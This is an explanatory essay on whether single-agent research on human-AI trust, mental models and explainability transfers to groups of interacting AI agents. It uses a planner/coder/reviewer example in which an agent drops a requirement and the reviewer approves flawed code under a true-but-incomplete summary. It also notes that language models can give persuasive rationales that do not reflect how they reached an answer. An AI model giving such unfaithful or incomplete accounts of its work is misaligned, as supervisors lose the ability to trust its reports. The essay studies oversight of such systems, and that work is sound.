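# Does research on human-AI teams and explainable AI, built on single agents, hold for groups of interacting AI agents?

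## The question and the terms it needs

Human-AI teaming is the study of how people and AI systems work together, and of when they do better together than either would alone. Researchers in a related field, explainable AI (XAI), look for ways to make an AI system's behaviour understandable to people and test whether understanding it helps them. Most work in both fields has paired one person with one system, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program or a volunteer deciding whether to accept a prediction.

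Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, is now often used in groups of agents. A generative agent is a program built on a large language model that plans, uses tools and acts towards a goal. A multi-agent system is a group of these agents contributing to one result. They divide the work, exchange messages and correct one another, while a person sets the task and receives the output. The question is whether findings about one person and one AI hold for such a group. The person still has limited attention and still tends to judge a source by its record, but the output now has several sources, and the person may never see most of the messages between them.

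*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one researcher at the AI company Anthropic directed dozens of agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They produced 13 million lines in 11 days, or nearly 14 lines a second. According to Anthropic, the researcher's mathematical input was limited to occasional high-level instructions. The researcher did not need to read the proof as it was written because Lean checked it, but most work that people give to agents has no such checker.

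### Mental models, explanation and transparency

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works and when it fails. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a research workshop proposal, traces the term to cognitive psychology and adds that people build the picture through use, starting from what they already know and expect. In its example of a wrong mental model, a user believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what to leave out. Some of the listed files may hold passwords, so the user may end up sending secrets to an outside company.

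The error boundary, the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong, is the part of the mental model that matters most to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. To find out what people believe about it, some researchers interview users or ask for drawings, while others have participants predict what the system will do next. Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method carries its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. A prediction test on one classifier and an interview about a group of agents may therefore give different results for reasons unrelated to the number of agents.

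An explanation is anything a system or its makers offer to make a decision understandable, such as highlighted words in a text or a reason in plain sentences. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision and explainability as the techniques that make it understandable, though they concede that many writers use the two words interchangeably. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour. Zhu and colleagues point out that a language model can write a persuasive rationale that does not reflect the computation behind its answer.

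Transparency means giving people the information they need to understand a system's state, the reasons for its behavior and what it is likely to do next. This is broader than explanation. For example, a progress bar makes a system a little more transparent without explaining its behavior.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice, whatever one feels about it. The standard source for the distinction is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) relays the definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. "Agent" in this older sense covers any machine or person one might depend on.

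The two call for different instruments. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, for instance a widely used scale of 12 items. One way to measure reliance is the weight of advice, which compares a person's estimate before and after seeing the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who prices a house at 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 240,000 and settles on 230,000 has moved 30,000 of a possible 40,000, for a value of 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

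When questionnaire and behavioural measures of trust are confused, findings that may both be true can seem to contradict each other. Scharowski and colleagues compare two such experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and explanations raised "trust", measured as how often people went along with the machine. In the other, by Cheng and colleagues, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and explanations did not change "trust", measured by a survey. An older study by Dzindolet and colleagues had already found that people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports the same gap between questionnaires and behaviour across multiple studies, and adds that experimenters most often use questionnaires.

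People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it for ordinary reasons. They may rely on a system they doubt because they are busy, or ignore one they rate highly because they are confident in their own judgment. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile competing definitions of trust, also proposes a model in which people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before forming an intention to depend on the system. So even a well-designed questionnaire about a group of agents does not show whether respondents will rely on the group's results.

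The aim is well-placed trust rather than more trust. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation where they should not, and disuse when they reject automation that would have helped. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Appropriate reliance is stricter, since it means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgment when the AI is wrong. A person who correctly believes that a system is right nine times in ten has calibrated trust, but may still accept the one answer that is wrong. Avoiding that takes some idea of the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. But Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely.

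### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

As an example, one person at a small software company supervises three agents. The planner is an orchestrator, which means it assigns work to the other agents and reports to the supervisor. The coder writes and tests programs. The reviewer reads the coder's work and approves it or sends it back. The supervisor asks for a way for customers to reset a forgotten password through an emailed link that expires after one hour.

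| Step | What passes between the agents | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planner sends the coder a brief: add password reset by email; links must expire | A short task list |
| Coding | The coder sends the reviewer new code in which links last 24 hours, with passing tests | A note that coding is under way |
| Review | The reviewer sends back two small faults, and the coder returns a corrected version | A note that review is under way |
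| Approval | The reviewer tells the planner that the code matches the brief | Nothing new |
| Report | Nothing further | A summary: password reset works, links expire, the reviewer approved |

The result is wrong, even though every line of the summary is true. The planner left out the one-hour limit when it shortened the request into a brief, so the coder picked a common limit instead. The reviewer compared the code with the same brief and found a match. The approval looks like a second opinion to the supervisor, but it doesn't show whether the time limit is right, because the reviewer never received the original request.

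Asking each agent to explain its own output would not help much. If asked about the 24 hours, the coder could faithfully answer that the brief required links to expire and that 24 hours is usual. To find the fault, the supervisor needs inter-agent traceability, the ability to follow how one agent's output shaped another's. Here, that means seeing that the planner received "one hour" but left it out of its output. Zhu and colleagues argue that current methods lack this ability. Tools exist for explaining a single model's output, but not for showing which message an agent misread or whether the agents were working from the same information.

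Losses of this kind follow from how such systems work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write an agent's choice of action as a = π(h), where h is the agent's own history of actions and observations and π is the rule, in practice a language model, that turns a history into a next step. Only the planner's h contains the one-hour limit. Whatever one agent needs from another's history has to fit into a message, and messages are shorter than histories. Anthropic describes this shortening as a benefit in its own research system, where subagents explore different parts of a question and condense their findings for a lead agent. The benefit depends on the condensed findings keeping the information the lead agent needs.

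Companies also have a financial reason to use this design. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Anthropic has advised customers to use an expensive model as a planner and cheaper ones as workers, and that this combination kept 96 percent of the expensive model's performance at 46 percent of the cost on one web-research test.

Messages between agents can also correct mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the August run, reproduces some of these exchanges. On the third day, one agent abandoned its planned route after another pointed out a mistake. On the fourth, an agent checked another's estimate that a lemma would take days and found that the lemma depended on a result the project had expected to take months. Agents usually checked a statement before others began to prove it, and caught several false ones early.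 Humans on the project occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. A supervisor who saw only the finished theorem would underestimate the group's ability to correct itself, whereas the supervisor of the password project overestimates that group's ability.

### One agent, independent agents, interacting agents

Kim and colleagues describe any agent system by its set of agents, the environment they act in, a communication pattern that sets which agents can message which others, and a policy for combining and directing their work. The number of agents and their communication pattern distinguish three settings that are easy to confuse.

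A single agent works in one loop with one history. It still counts as one agent if it uses tools or criticises its own drafts. If a single agent had handled the password request, the one-hour limit would normally have been in its history when it checked its code.

Independent agents work or advise side by side without affecting one another. The supervisor might give the full request to three coders that receive nothing from each other, then choose among three finished versions. If one version uses 24 hours and the others use one hour, the supervisor can see the disagreement. Independence here means only that the agents exchange no messages. Three copies of one model can still make the same mistake, so agreement among them may be weaker evidence than it looks.

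Interacting agents are agents whose outputs become one another's inputs. Kim and colleagues distinguish systems in which all messages run through an orchestrator, systems in which the agents all write to one another, and systems that combine the two. The planner, coder and reviewer form a combined system, since the planner directs the work while the coder and reviewer also exchange versions with each other.

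The difference shows up even with no person involved. Kim and colleagues ran all these designs on the same tasks, with the same tools and matched computing budgets, using models from 2025 and earlier. On a test of web research, independent agents did 35 percent worse than a single agent, while agents that debated with one another did 9 percent better. Part of that gap arises because the program that collected the independent agents' answers joined them together without comparing them. A person choosing among the answers might do better, which is a reason to study the person in each setting separately rather than assume that a result from one holds in the other.

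Interaction between agents makes it harder for people to form an accurate mental model. Suppose that the coder gets 10 jobs in 100 wrong, and that the reviewer, over its whole record, catches eight faults out of ten. If it catches the same share of this coder's faults, two jobs in 100 go out wrong. If both agents run on the same model and the reviewer tends to miss the faults that the coder tends to make, the figure may be close to ten. A supervisor who knew both track records perfectly could not tell which figure was right, because that depends on how the two agents' errors overlap. People in an experiment with one AI have no chance to learn this kind of fact about a pair of agents.

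The measures have a similar problem. Weight of advice needs one piece of advice to compare with the person's estimate, but three independent advisers give three. When a group reports through a planner, the person gets a single piece of advice and the formula works again, but we can't tell from the result whether the person relied on the coder's skill, the reviewer's approval or the planner's summary of both.

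### The transfer question

Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*. They interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who build and use multi-agent generative tools, and they write that earlier studies of mental models, explainability and human-AI teaming "often assume single-agent contexts". They note that explanations suited to the user's expertise have improved people's understanding of single systems, but that it remains unclear how this principle transfers when several interacting agents produce an output together.

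The claim is plausible, but it needs testing. Naik and colleagues support it with three citations, not a count of studies. They also acknowledge that some of the earlier work concerned multi-agent systems, though ones "without generative capabilities". Researchers have studied how people supervised several automated aids, and fleets of robots, before there were language models.

The older studies can therefore differ from the planner, coder and reviewer in more than one way. An experiment with a single language model uses the same kind of machine but doesn't involve a group. A study of several alarms involves a group of sorts, but the alarms may never influence one another. Robots in a swarm do influence one another, but through signals that their designers fixed in advance. Generative agents exchange free text, and they can drop a time limit from a brief even if nobody listed that as a possible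 fault. How much of an older result still holds depends on which of these differences affect it, and that depends on what its theory assumed about the thing people were trusting.

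## Theories of trust, mental models and explanation, and where they assume one agent

Much of the research on people and AI draws on five frameworks: a theory of trust in automation, an account of how people learn where an AI fails, a theory of shared understanding in teams, a model of transparent interfaces, and a family of methods for explaining single predictions. Each assumes a single agent at a particular step, usually where it refers to the agent's record, goal or input, though none has a rule that limits it to one agent. A group of interacting agents may have no single record, goal or input.

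### Trust in automation

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. People infer one kind from another. Someone who watches a machine perform well may infer that its algorithms are sound, and someone who has only read about its purpose may trust it before seeing it run.

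Trust also affects what people learn about a system. A person who distrusts a system avoids it, and so sees little evidence that could change their mind. Lee and See note that this is a particular problem with automation that carries out actions. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how the automatic controller would have run it. The supervisor of the planner, coder and reviewer has a different problem, because even relying on the reviewer every day doesn't show them how it works.

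The trust literature implies that a person should accept the AI's answer when the AI is more likely than they are to be right on that case. Lee and See don't state the rule in this form, but they report that operators tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine and hand over control when they trust themselves less. To derive the rule, suppose a right answer gains g and a wrong one loses l, whoever gives it. If the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability q, accepting the AI's answer is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average, and deciding alone is worth qg − (1 − q)l. Accepting is worth more exactly when p is greater than q.

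Following this rule takes more than calibrated trust. Lee and See also want trust to be specific. A person's trust has high functional specificity when it reflects what each part of a system can do, and low functional specificity when it reflects the system as a whole.

The theory allows for several components, but it still assumes one agent, less obviously, by treating each component's capability as independent of the others. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that were functionally independent of it. Those people were right to judge the controllers separately, because one controller's fault did not make another less reliable. But the reviewer's reliability depends on the planner. It may catch eight faults in ten when the planner's brief is complete, but none of the faults that come from a gap in the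 brief. Nobody can quantify the reviewer's reliability without knowing what the planner sends it.

Job titles can hide this dependence. Lee and See point out that people often trust someone because of their role. For example, they trust engineers partly because of the profession's education and regulation. People may give some of the same trust to an agent called a reviewer, though a paragraph of instructions may be all that makes it one.

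Lee and See come closest to discussing interacting agents in a passage about several people who share responsibility for a machine. Each person needs what Lee and See call meta trust, which is trust that the others' trust in the machine is appropriate. In 2004 they described this as unexplored. The supervisor needs something like meta trust, because accepting the reviewer's approval means trusting that the reviewer relied on the coder's work and tests to the right degree.

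### Learning where an AI fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reduce the problem of trust to knowing which cases the AI gets right. In each round of a repeating cycle, the environment supplies an input x, the AI recommends an action h(x), the person accepts or overrides it, and a reward reflects the outcome. The error boundary is a function f that labels each pair of input and recommendation as correct or incorrect. The person's mental model, m, also labels recommendations as correct or incorrect, but it uses only x′, the features the person can see.

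In their experiments, a worker gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for overriding. If p is the probability that the recommendation was correct, accepting made money on average only when 4p was greater than 16(1 − p), or when p was above 80 percent. When mistakes cost more than successes earn, a person should sometimes reject an AI that is probably right.

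In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people formed better mental models of an AI when its error boundary was parsimonious and not stochastic. A parsimonious boundary has a short description. In their example, a medical program that errs for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure has a less parsimonious boundary than one that errs only for the first group. A boundary is stochastic when its description doesn't cleanly separate errors from correct answers. If the program errs for only 90 percent of the patients who fit the description, even someone who has learned the description perfectly will wrongly expect errors for the other 10 percent.

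Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that the AI is a single classifier, which assigns each input to a category. Their mathematics also fits a group of agents that takes in a request and returns a program, since the group too turns an input x into an output h(x). But the person must be able to see the features that predict errors, and h must stay the same long enough for the person to learn it. Interaction between agents could undermine both conditions.

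### How three simple boundaries combine

Suppose that each agent at the software company has one simple weakness. The planner fails on ambiguous requests. The coder fails on database tasks. The reviewer catches the coder's errors only if tests exist, and it can't catch the planner's errors because it sees only the brief. The group's result is then wrong when

the request is ambiguous, OR (it is a database task AND no tests exist).

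One condition is enough to describe each agent's weakness, but describing the group's boundary takes three conditions, combined in a particular way. Suppose also that 10 percent of requests are ambiguous, 20 percent are database tasks and half have tests, and that these features are independent. The group then fails on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 19 percent of requests.

The payoffs from *Beyond Accuracy* show how much knowing the boundary is worth. A supervisor who knows only that the group is right 81 percent of the time should accept everything, and will earn an average of 0.2 cents per request. One who knows the full boundary and can check all three conditions will reject all the wrong results and no others, and earn 3.24 cents. A supervisor who can recognise ambiguous requests and database tasks but can't see whether tests exist will find that clear database tasks fail half the time,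 apparently at random, even though the agents behave with complete regularity. The best policy is then to reject all clear database tasks, which lowers the average to 2.88 cents. Bansal and colleagues list this mismatch, where the person lacks a feature that determines the outcome, among the causes of stochastic boundaries.

The boundary also moves whenever the company replaces an agent:

| Change | The group fails when |
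|---|---|
| None | The request is ambiguous, or it is a database task without tests |
| A new planner asks the supervisor about anything ambiguous | It is a database task without tests |
| A new coder handles databases but fails on time zones | The request is ambiguous, or it is a time-zone task without tests |
| A new reviewer writes its own tests | The request is ambiguous |

Some changes are harder to anticipate because the coder's weakness concerns the briefs it receives, while the supervisor sees only the original requests. If a new planner starts telling the coder to store every reset link in a database, an ordinary password request becomes a database task. The coder then starts failing at work it used to do correctly, even though nobody has changed the coder.

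The overlap between errors, which made the coder and reviewer hard to judge as a pair, also matters in a longer chain. If a job takes three steps, each 90 percent reliable, and no step corrects another, the success rate for the whole job depends on how the errors overlap. It is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent if the errors are independent, 90 percent if they always fall on the same jobs, and 70 percent if no two steps fail on the same job.

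The number of possible failure points between agents grows faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise channels, or 3 for three agents, 45 for ten and 780 for forty. Routing every message through an orchestrator reduces the number of channels to n − 1, or 9 for ten agents, but the whole group then depends on how well the orchestrator summarises.

### Shared mental models

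Only one of the five frameworks, shared mental models, started with groups. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, credits the idea to Converse, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, who proposed it in the early 1990s as a way to study team training. Their theory is that people who understand the task and one another's roles in similar ways can predict what their teammates will need and do, and so work together better. Studies of human teams have linked the quality of these shared models to performance.

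*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) lists four parts of the shared picture: the task, the equipment, the knowledge and skills of the team's members, and their interaction, meaning who is responsible for what and who acts when. The supervisor in the password project may have been right about the first three but was wrong about the fourth, not knowing that the reviewer checks code against the planner's brief. Members of a human team can often learn such things by taking part in the interaction, whereas here the supervisor has to form a picture of exchanges between others.

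The original theory fits this situation fairly well. The National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, have quoted a definition by Salas, Bowers and Cannon-Bowers that requires only that a team have two or more members who share goals, have assigned roles and depend on one another. The 2022 review likewise covers teams with at least one human and at least one artificial agent. Writers tend to assume one agent when they apply the theory to AI. Tong argues that explanations should build all four parts of the shared model, and gives a sample explanation for each. In every sample, a single AI describes its own objective, its limits or how it divides work with a person.

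The same thing happens in Jain and Khurana (2026), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, a research agenda written for a conference on multi-agent systems. They want AI systems to build and revise an understanding of a problem together with an expert. In their example, a teacher's AI assistant notices that a pupil draws correct diagrams of Newton's third law but explains them wrongly, and suggests that the pupil may be confused about the words. The teacher and the assistant test the idea together. Their formal sketch has one expert and one assistant, each with a model of the world, W, and a set of goals, G. The assistant should maximise roughly

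J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected reward from the task, with later rewards discounted by γ. The terms d_W and d_G measure how far the assistant's world model and goals are from the expert's, and the two λs weight these distances. Jain and Khurana present the formula as an idealisation, because nobody can observe an expert's mental model directly.

With three agents, d_W would have to become six distances, three between the supervisor and the agents and three among the agents, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. The coder and the reviewer agree perfectly about the brief, but both differ from the supervisor on the point that matters. An average over all six distances would still count their agreement as a strength of the team. Jain and Khurana see a version of this danger even with a single assistant. They don't want it to copy an expert's beliefs,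 because disagreement can expose an error.

### Transparency for "the agent"

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what an interface should show to someone who supervises an autonomous system. Their model, known as SAT, came out of the US Army Research Laboratory. It borrows from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. SAT has three corresponding levels of information about the agent:

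- Level 1: its current state, goals and proposed actions
- Level 2: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account
- Level 3: its predictions, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty

The levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. They aim for appropriate reliance, so showing people more about an unreliable agent should make them trust it less.

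Each level describes one agent's goals, reasoning and predictions. A designer could apply the model to a group by repeating it for every member. For the password project, the display might look like this:

| Level | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Deliver password reset | Build reset with expiring links | Check the code against the brief |
| 2. Reasoning | The coder and reviewer have the right skills | 24 hours is a usual limit | The code does what the brief asks |
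| 3. Prediction | The work will finish today | The tests will pass | Serious faults are unlikely |

An attentive supervisor could find the fault by noticing the 24 hours, so this display is better than the planner's summary. But it doesn't show that the planner received a one-hour limit and failed to pass it on, because SAT has no level for messages between agents. The display also grows to 30 entries for ten agents. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to add to an operator's workload, but the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found mixed evidence, including several studies in which greater transparency did not make people feel busier.

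SAT's developers have also considered systems with several machines. Their 2014 report includes planning software for several unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews work on multiple subordinate robots and on an agent that recommends plans. The model can work for many machines if one planner makes the decisions, because the planner's goals and reasoning then explain most of what the machines do. It works less well when the decisions come from interactions between agents.

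The National Academies partly fill the gap. They distinguish display transparency, which shows in real time what a system is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons for what it did afterwards. They add that teams also need to know things such as how the members have divided the work and what each is doing now, since both can change during a task. But they wrote in 2022 that the effects of group dynamics and distributed responsibility on human-AI interaction remained largely unexplored.

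### Explaining a single prediction

Feature attribution, a common way to explain what a model did in one case, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose a hospital's program puts a patient's risk of readmission at 62 percent, when the average is 30 percent. An attribution might assign 20 points to the patient's age, 15 to blood pressure and −3 to a short previous stay, which add up to the 32-point difference. The widely used methods LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box and calculate these numbers from how its outputs respond to changes in its inputs.

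Attribution requires a fixed list of inputs, one output and one function that maps the inputs to the output. Zhu and colleagues argue that groups of agents violate these assumptions, because the agents plan and act over time and each one's output changes what the others receive. In the password project, an attribution for the coder's choice of 24 hours would divide the credit among the words of the brief. It could give no credit to "one hour", because those words never reached the coder.

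The same idea, however, works much better when applied to the whole group. The supervisor could delete "one hour" from the original request and run the project again. If the links still last 24 hours, the phrase probably had no influence on the result, and the supervisor has found the fault without reading any messages. The test would need several repetitions because language models' output varies from run to run, and it wouldn't show which agent dropped the limit.

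Another option is to treat the agents as the features and divide the credit for the result among them. Zhu and colleagues reject using SHAP for this, which relies on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible subgroup. They object that the parts of an agent system can't replace one another, so most subgroups couldn't do anything. This objection seems too strong, because the Shapley value doesn't require players to be interchangeable, and a subgroup that produces nothing can have a value of zero. The harder problem is that an agent's share of the credit or blame doesn't explain what it did wrong. For example, a supervisor could learn that the planner deserved 40 percent of the blame without learning what it had left out.

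### Can a group count as one agent?

Deleting a phrase from the request works because it tests the group from outside, without examining its members. This suggests that all five frameworks could apply to groups if we treat the whole group as the one agent they assume.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a language model from the system around it. The model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, while the system is software that uses one or more models, often with tools and elaborate prompts. People deal with systems, so an explanation of the model alone may not account for what they see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider multi-agent systems a notable case because they can show emergent behaviour. They compare such systems to a flock of birds or a marketplace, which someone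 could fail to understand even after studying every bird or trader.

A small change to the running example makes the same point. If the three agents stay the same but the reviewer also receives the supervisor's original request, the reviewer sees the one-hour limit and can reject the code. Each agent still turns inputs into outputs in the same way, but the group behaves differently. Explaining each agent separately therefore cannot be enough to explain the group.

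Zhu and colleagues go further and write that some failures of agent systems cannot be explained by adding up explanations of the components. Whether that is right depends on what is added up. In the password project, the explanations of each agent lacked only the connections between agents, and adding a record of who sent what to whom explains the failure completely.

Their better evidence is about what people can follow in practice. An error at one step may cause a visible failure only seven steps later. The explanations come in forms that nobody can combine, such as highlighted pixels for one component and a log of actions for another. When a system handles many users at once, a failure can leave thousands of partial explanations, most of them irrelevant. These are good reasons to doubt that a supervisor could assemble an explanation from the parts, but they don't show that no explanation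 exists.

Single AI models also have hidden complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers know every number inside a neural network and can calculate its output for any input, but still do not understand how it works. If hidden complexity were enough to stop people from treating something as one agent, they couldn't treat a single language model as one either.

People can rely on a single AI model without seeing inside it because they can learn from its results. A group of agents that takes requests and returns answers through a fixed interface provides the same kind of evidence. Lee and See's theory allows for this, since people can trust an entire system as well as one of its parts, and so does research on mental models. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes work by Jens Rasmussen suggesting that people keep several pictures of a system, at different levels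 of detail, and use whichever one has enough information for the task.

Treating the group as one agent is reasonable when the supervisor only has to accept or reject its results, the group's members and connections stay the same, and feedback arrives often enough to learn from. The supervisor then needs to know how likely the group is to be right on this case, and can estimate that from similar past cases. The agents' internal exchanges matter to the supervisor only if seeing them improves that estimate. If the agents store notes between jobs, the same request may produce different results at different times, which makes past cases a poorer guide.

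The approach breaks down when the group changes. Suppose the company installs a new coder that handles databases perfectly. A supervisor who knows only that the group has failed on 19 requests in 100 must collect new evidence, while one who knows how the parts fit together can immediately predict that the rate will fall to 10 in 100, all of them ambiguous requests. A supervisor also needs to know the parts to make repairs. The test with the deleted phrase shows that the group lost the time limit, but not which agent lost it, and a supervisor who responds by rewriting the coder's instructions will have fixed the wrong agent. And if the supervisor starts sending instructions directly to the coder, the group no longer has the fixed interface that the approach depends on.

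Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in accounts of a model. An account has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's own. They define these steps in terms of the layers of a neural network, and the natural counterparts in a group of agents are the messages. An account that treats the group as one agent can predict every result correctly without describing any messages, which is enough for deciding what to accept but not for finding out what went wrong. They also argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on what someone wants to do with it. On that view, the two sides of this dispute are often answering different questions.

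Trust in a group may not follow from trust in its members. Lee and See report that studies of people have found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in specific others, and that employees trust a supervisor for different reasons than they trust the organisation. An experiment that asks people to rate their trust in each agent may therefore reveal little about whether those people will accept the group's output.

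### Proposals for explaining whole systems

Several recent papers argue that explanation research should move from models to systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. They see no reason in principle why researchers could not look for causal mechanisms in a whole system, and they attribute the field's focus on single models to its history. They think there is room for a new field of system-level explanation. One existing example is reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, though this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

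Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, reviewed 180 studies of trust, risk and security in systems of language-model agents. They also compared ten earlier surveys and judged that none had addressed explainability. They argue that research on these systems has concentrated on planning and coordination instead. One of their suggestions is a Component Synergy Score, which would measure how well the agents work together. As with any single score, a supervisor could learn from it that collaboration was poor without learning which message caused the problem.

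Zhu and colleagues call for tools that trace causes across many steps, follow an error as it spreads, translate between different kinds of explanation and separate jobs that run at the same time. They want companies to build these tools into the platforms that run agents, so that each customer doesn't have to invent its own. They also discuss a 2025 proposal by Been Kim and colleagues for "agentic interpretability", in which a language model explains things through conversation and adapts to what the user already understands. Zhu and colleagues warn that the explanation would then depend on which questions the user asks, making it hard to reproduce or compare. For example, a user who doesn't suspect that a time limit is missing may never ask about it.

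These papers are conceptual, and none tests its proposals on people who supervise agents. But Zhu and colleagues suggest judging such tools by planting known failures in a system and measuring whether an explanation helps people predict, prevent or diagnose them. By that standard, a trace of the password project would succeed if supervisors who used it found the lost hour more often than supervisors who had only the three agents' separate explanations.

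## Experiments with one person and one AI

Most of the evidence about how explanations affect people comes from experiments in which one participant works with one AI. In a typical experiment, the participant decides, case by case, whether to follow the AI's recommendation. The researchers know the right answers and can change one thing at a time, such as whether an explanation appears.

### Learning when an AI fails

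Bansal and colleagues tested their ideas about error boundaries with a game in which participants inspected objects on an assembly line for defects, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. The researchers generated the defect rule at random, so participants couldn't learn to recognise defects themselves. Participants could accept Marvin's recommendation, for the 4-cent gain or 16-cent loss described earlier, or press a button that gave the right answer but paid nothing. To score well, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong. Each condition had 25 crowd workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed honest participants who found the game hard, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

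People learned mostly by losing money. In one version, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. One worker learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, then lost money by following it on small blue ones, and later followed it on a small red one again. The worker made most of these mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter.

Participants scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to fall as the number of visible features grew. The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered too. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule, and on no others, the share of participants making the best choice rose as the game went on. When it failed on 85 percent of those objects and 15 percent of all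 the others, the share stayed near half. The payoffs may be part of the reason. With these added errors, accepting an object outside the rule earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4, so the best policy paid little and often led to a loss.

The planner, coder and reviewer have the harder kind of error boundary, with two separate ways to fail. Their supervisor would also have to learn it in worse conditions than Marvin's players, who found out at once whether they had chosen well and worked with an AI that never changed. In earlier work that they cite, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an AI with a more accurate one could make the team perform worse, because the new one failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. Little research has followed up on the shape of error boundaries. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper,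 notes that comparisons of different error patterns are still rare.

### Explanations and agreement

By 2020, several research teams had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

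For their own experiment, the researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or sentences for reviews and a short argument written by a person for logic questions. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right.

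On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, higher than either alone, which is called complementary performance. People who also saw the words behind the AI's answer reached 88 percent, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a person instead of a program did not raise accuracy, though more participants found them useful (53 percent against 38 percent on beer reviews).

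Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 percent on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they saw the AI make obvious mistakes and may have become warier of it. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of people on this task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 percent on the logic questions. The effect of an explanation therefore seems to depend on whether people can recognise the AI's errors. The supervisor of the password project never sees the 24-hour figure, which they would immediately recognise as an error.

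### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put results from different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

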